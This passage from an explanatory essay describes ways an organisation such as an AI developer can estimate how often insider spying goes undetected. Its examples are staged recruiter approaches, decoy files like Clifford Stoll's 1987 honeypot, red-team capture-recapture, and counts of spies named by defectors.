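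Detection times from real attacks are harder to interpret. The security firm Mandiant reported that intruders typically went unnoticed in the networks it investigated for 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. Part of that drop came from ransomware gangs announcing themselves to demand payment. The figures also leave out intruders nobody found.

Staged approaches to employees could help a developer estimate how often spies contact its staff. Suppose a tester posing as a foreign recruiter contacts 100 employees, and 30 report it. If the company also receives 12 reports of real approaches that year, the true number may be about 40, since employees seem to report 30 percent of them. Real recruiters are likely to be subtler than the tester, so 40 is probably too low. But if reports of real approaches rise to 20 the next year, while the reporting rate in a new test stays at 30 percent, the company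 has reason to think that spies are approaching its staff more often.

Decoy files can catch real thieves as well as measure detection. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, invented a missile-defense project and filled an account with fake documents about it. A hacker spent long enough reading them for the authorities to trace his connection to West Germany, where he and his associates were selling what they found to the KGB. A man in Pittsburgh later wrote asking for more information about the project, which only someone who had seen the stolen files would have known about.

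An AI developer could plant fake research notes or passwords that no employee has any reason to open. If 20 of the 200 documents in a folder are decoys, someone who opens 10 at random has about a 66 percent chance of opening at least one decoy. A program like Snowden's, which copied everything on a list, would open nearly all of them. Decoys are less useful for protecting the weights themselves, because an insider is likely to know which file is real. And if nobody opens a decoy, the developer can't tell whether its staff are honest or have worked out where the decoys are.

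Capture-recapture is also more practical here. Two red teams can search separately for ways into the same system and then compare lists. If they find many of the same weaknesses, few easy ones probably remain. Both teams are likely to miss obscure flaws, just as investigators miss careful spies, so the estimate of the total will again be too low. But a developer can repeat the exercise after making repairs and see whether the teams have to work harder to find a way in.

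None of these tests can measure how well a government recruits informants inside a foreign service. To measure that, an agency could record how many spies it already knew about whenever a new defector or set of files identified some. If a defector named ten spies and the agency already knew about six, it would have some evidence of how much it had been missing. Congress's intelligence committees could ask for these counts in secret and compare one decade with another without exposing the source.
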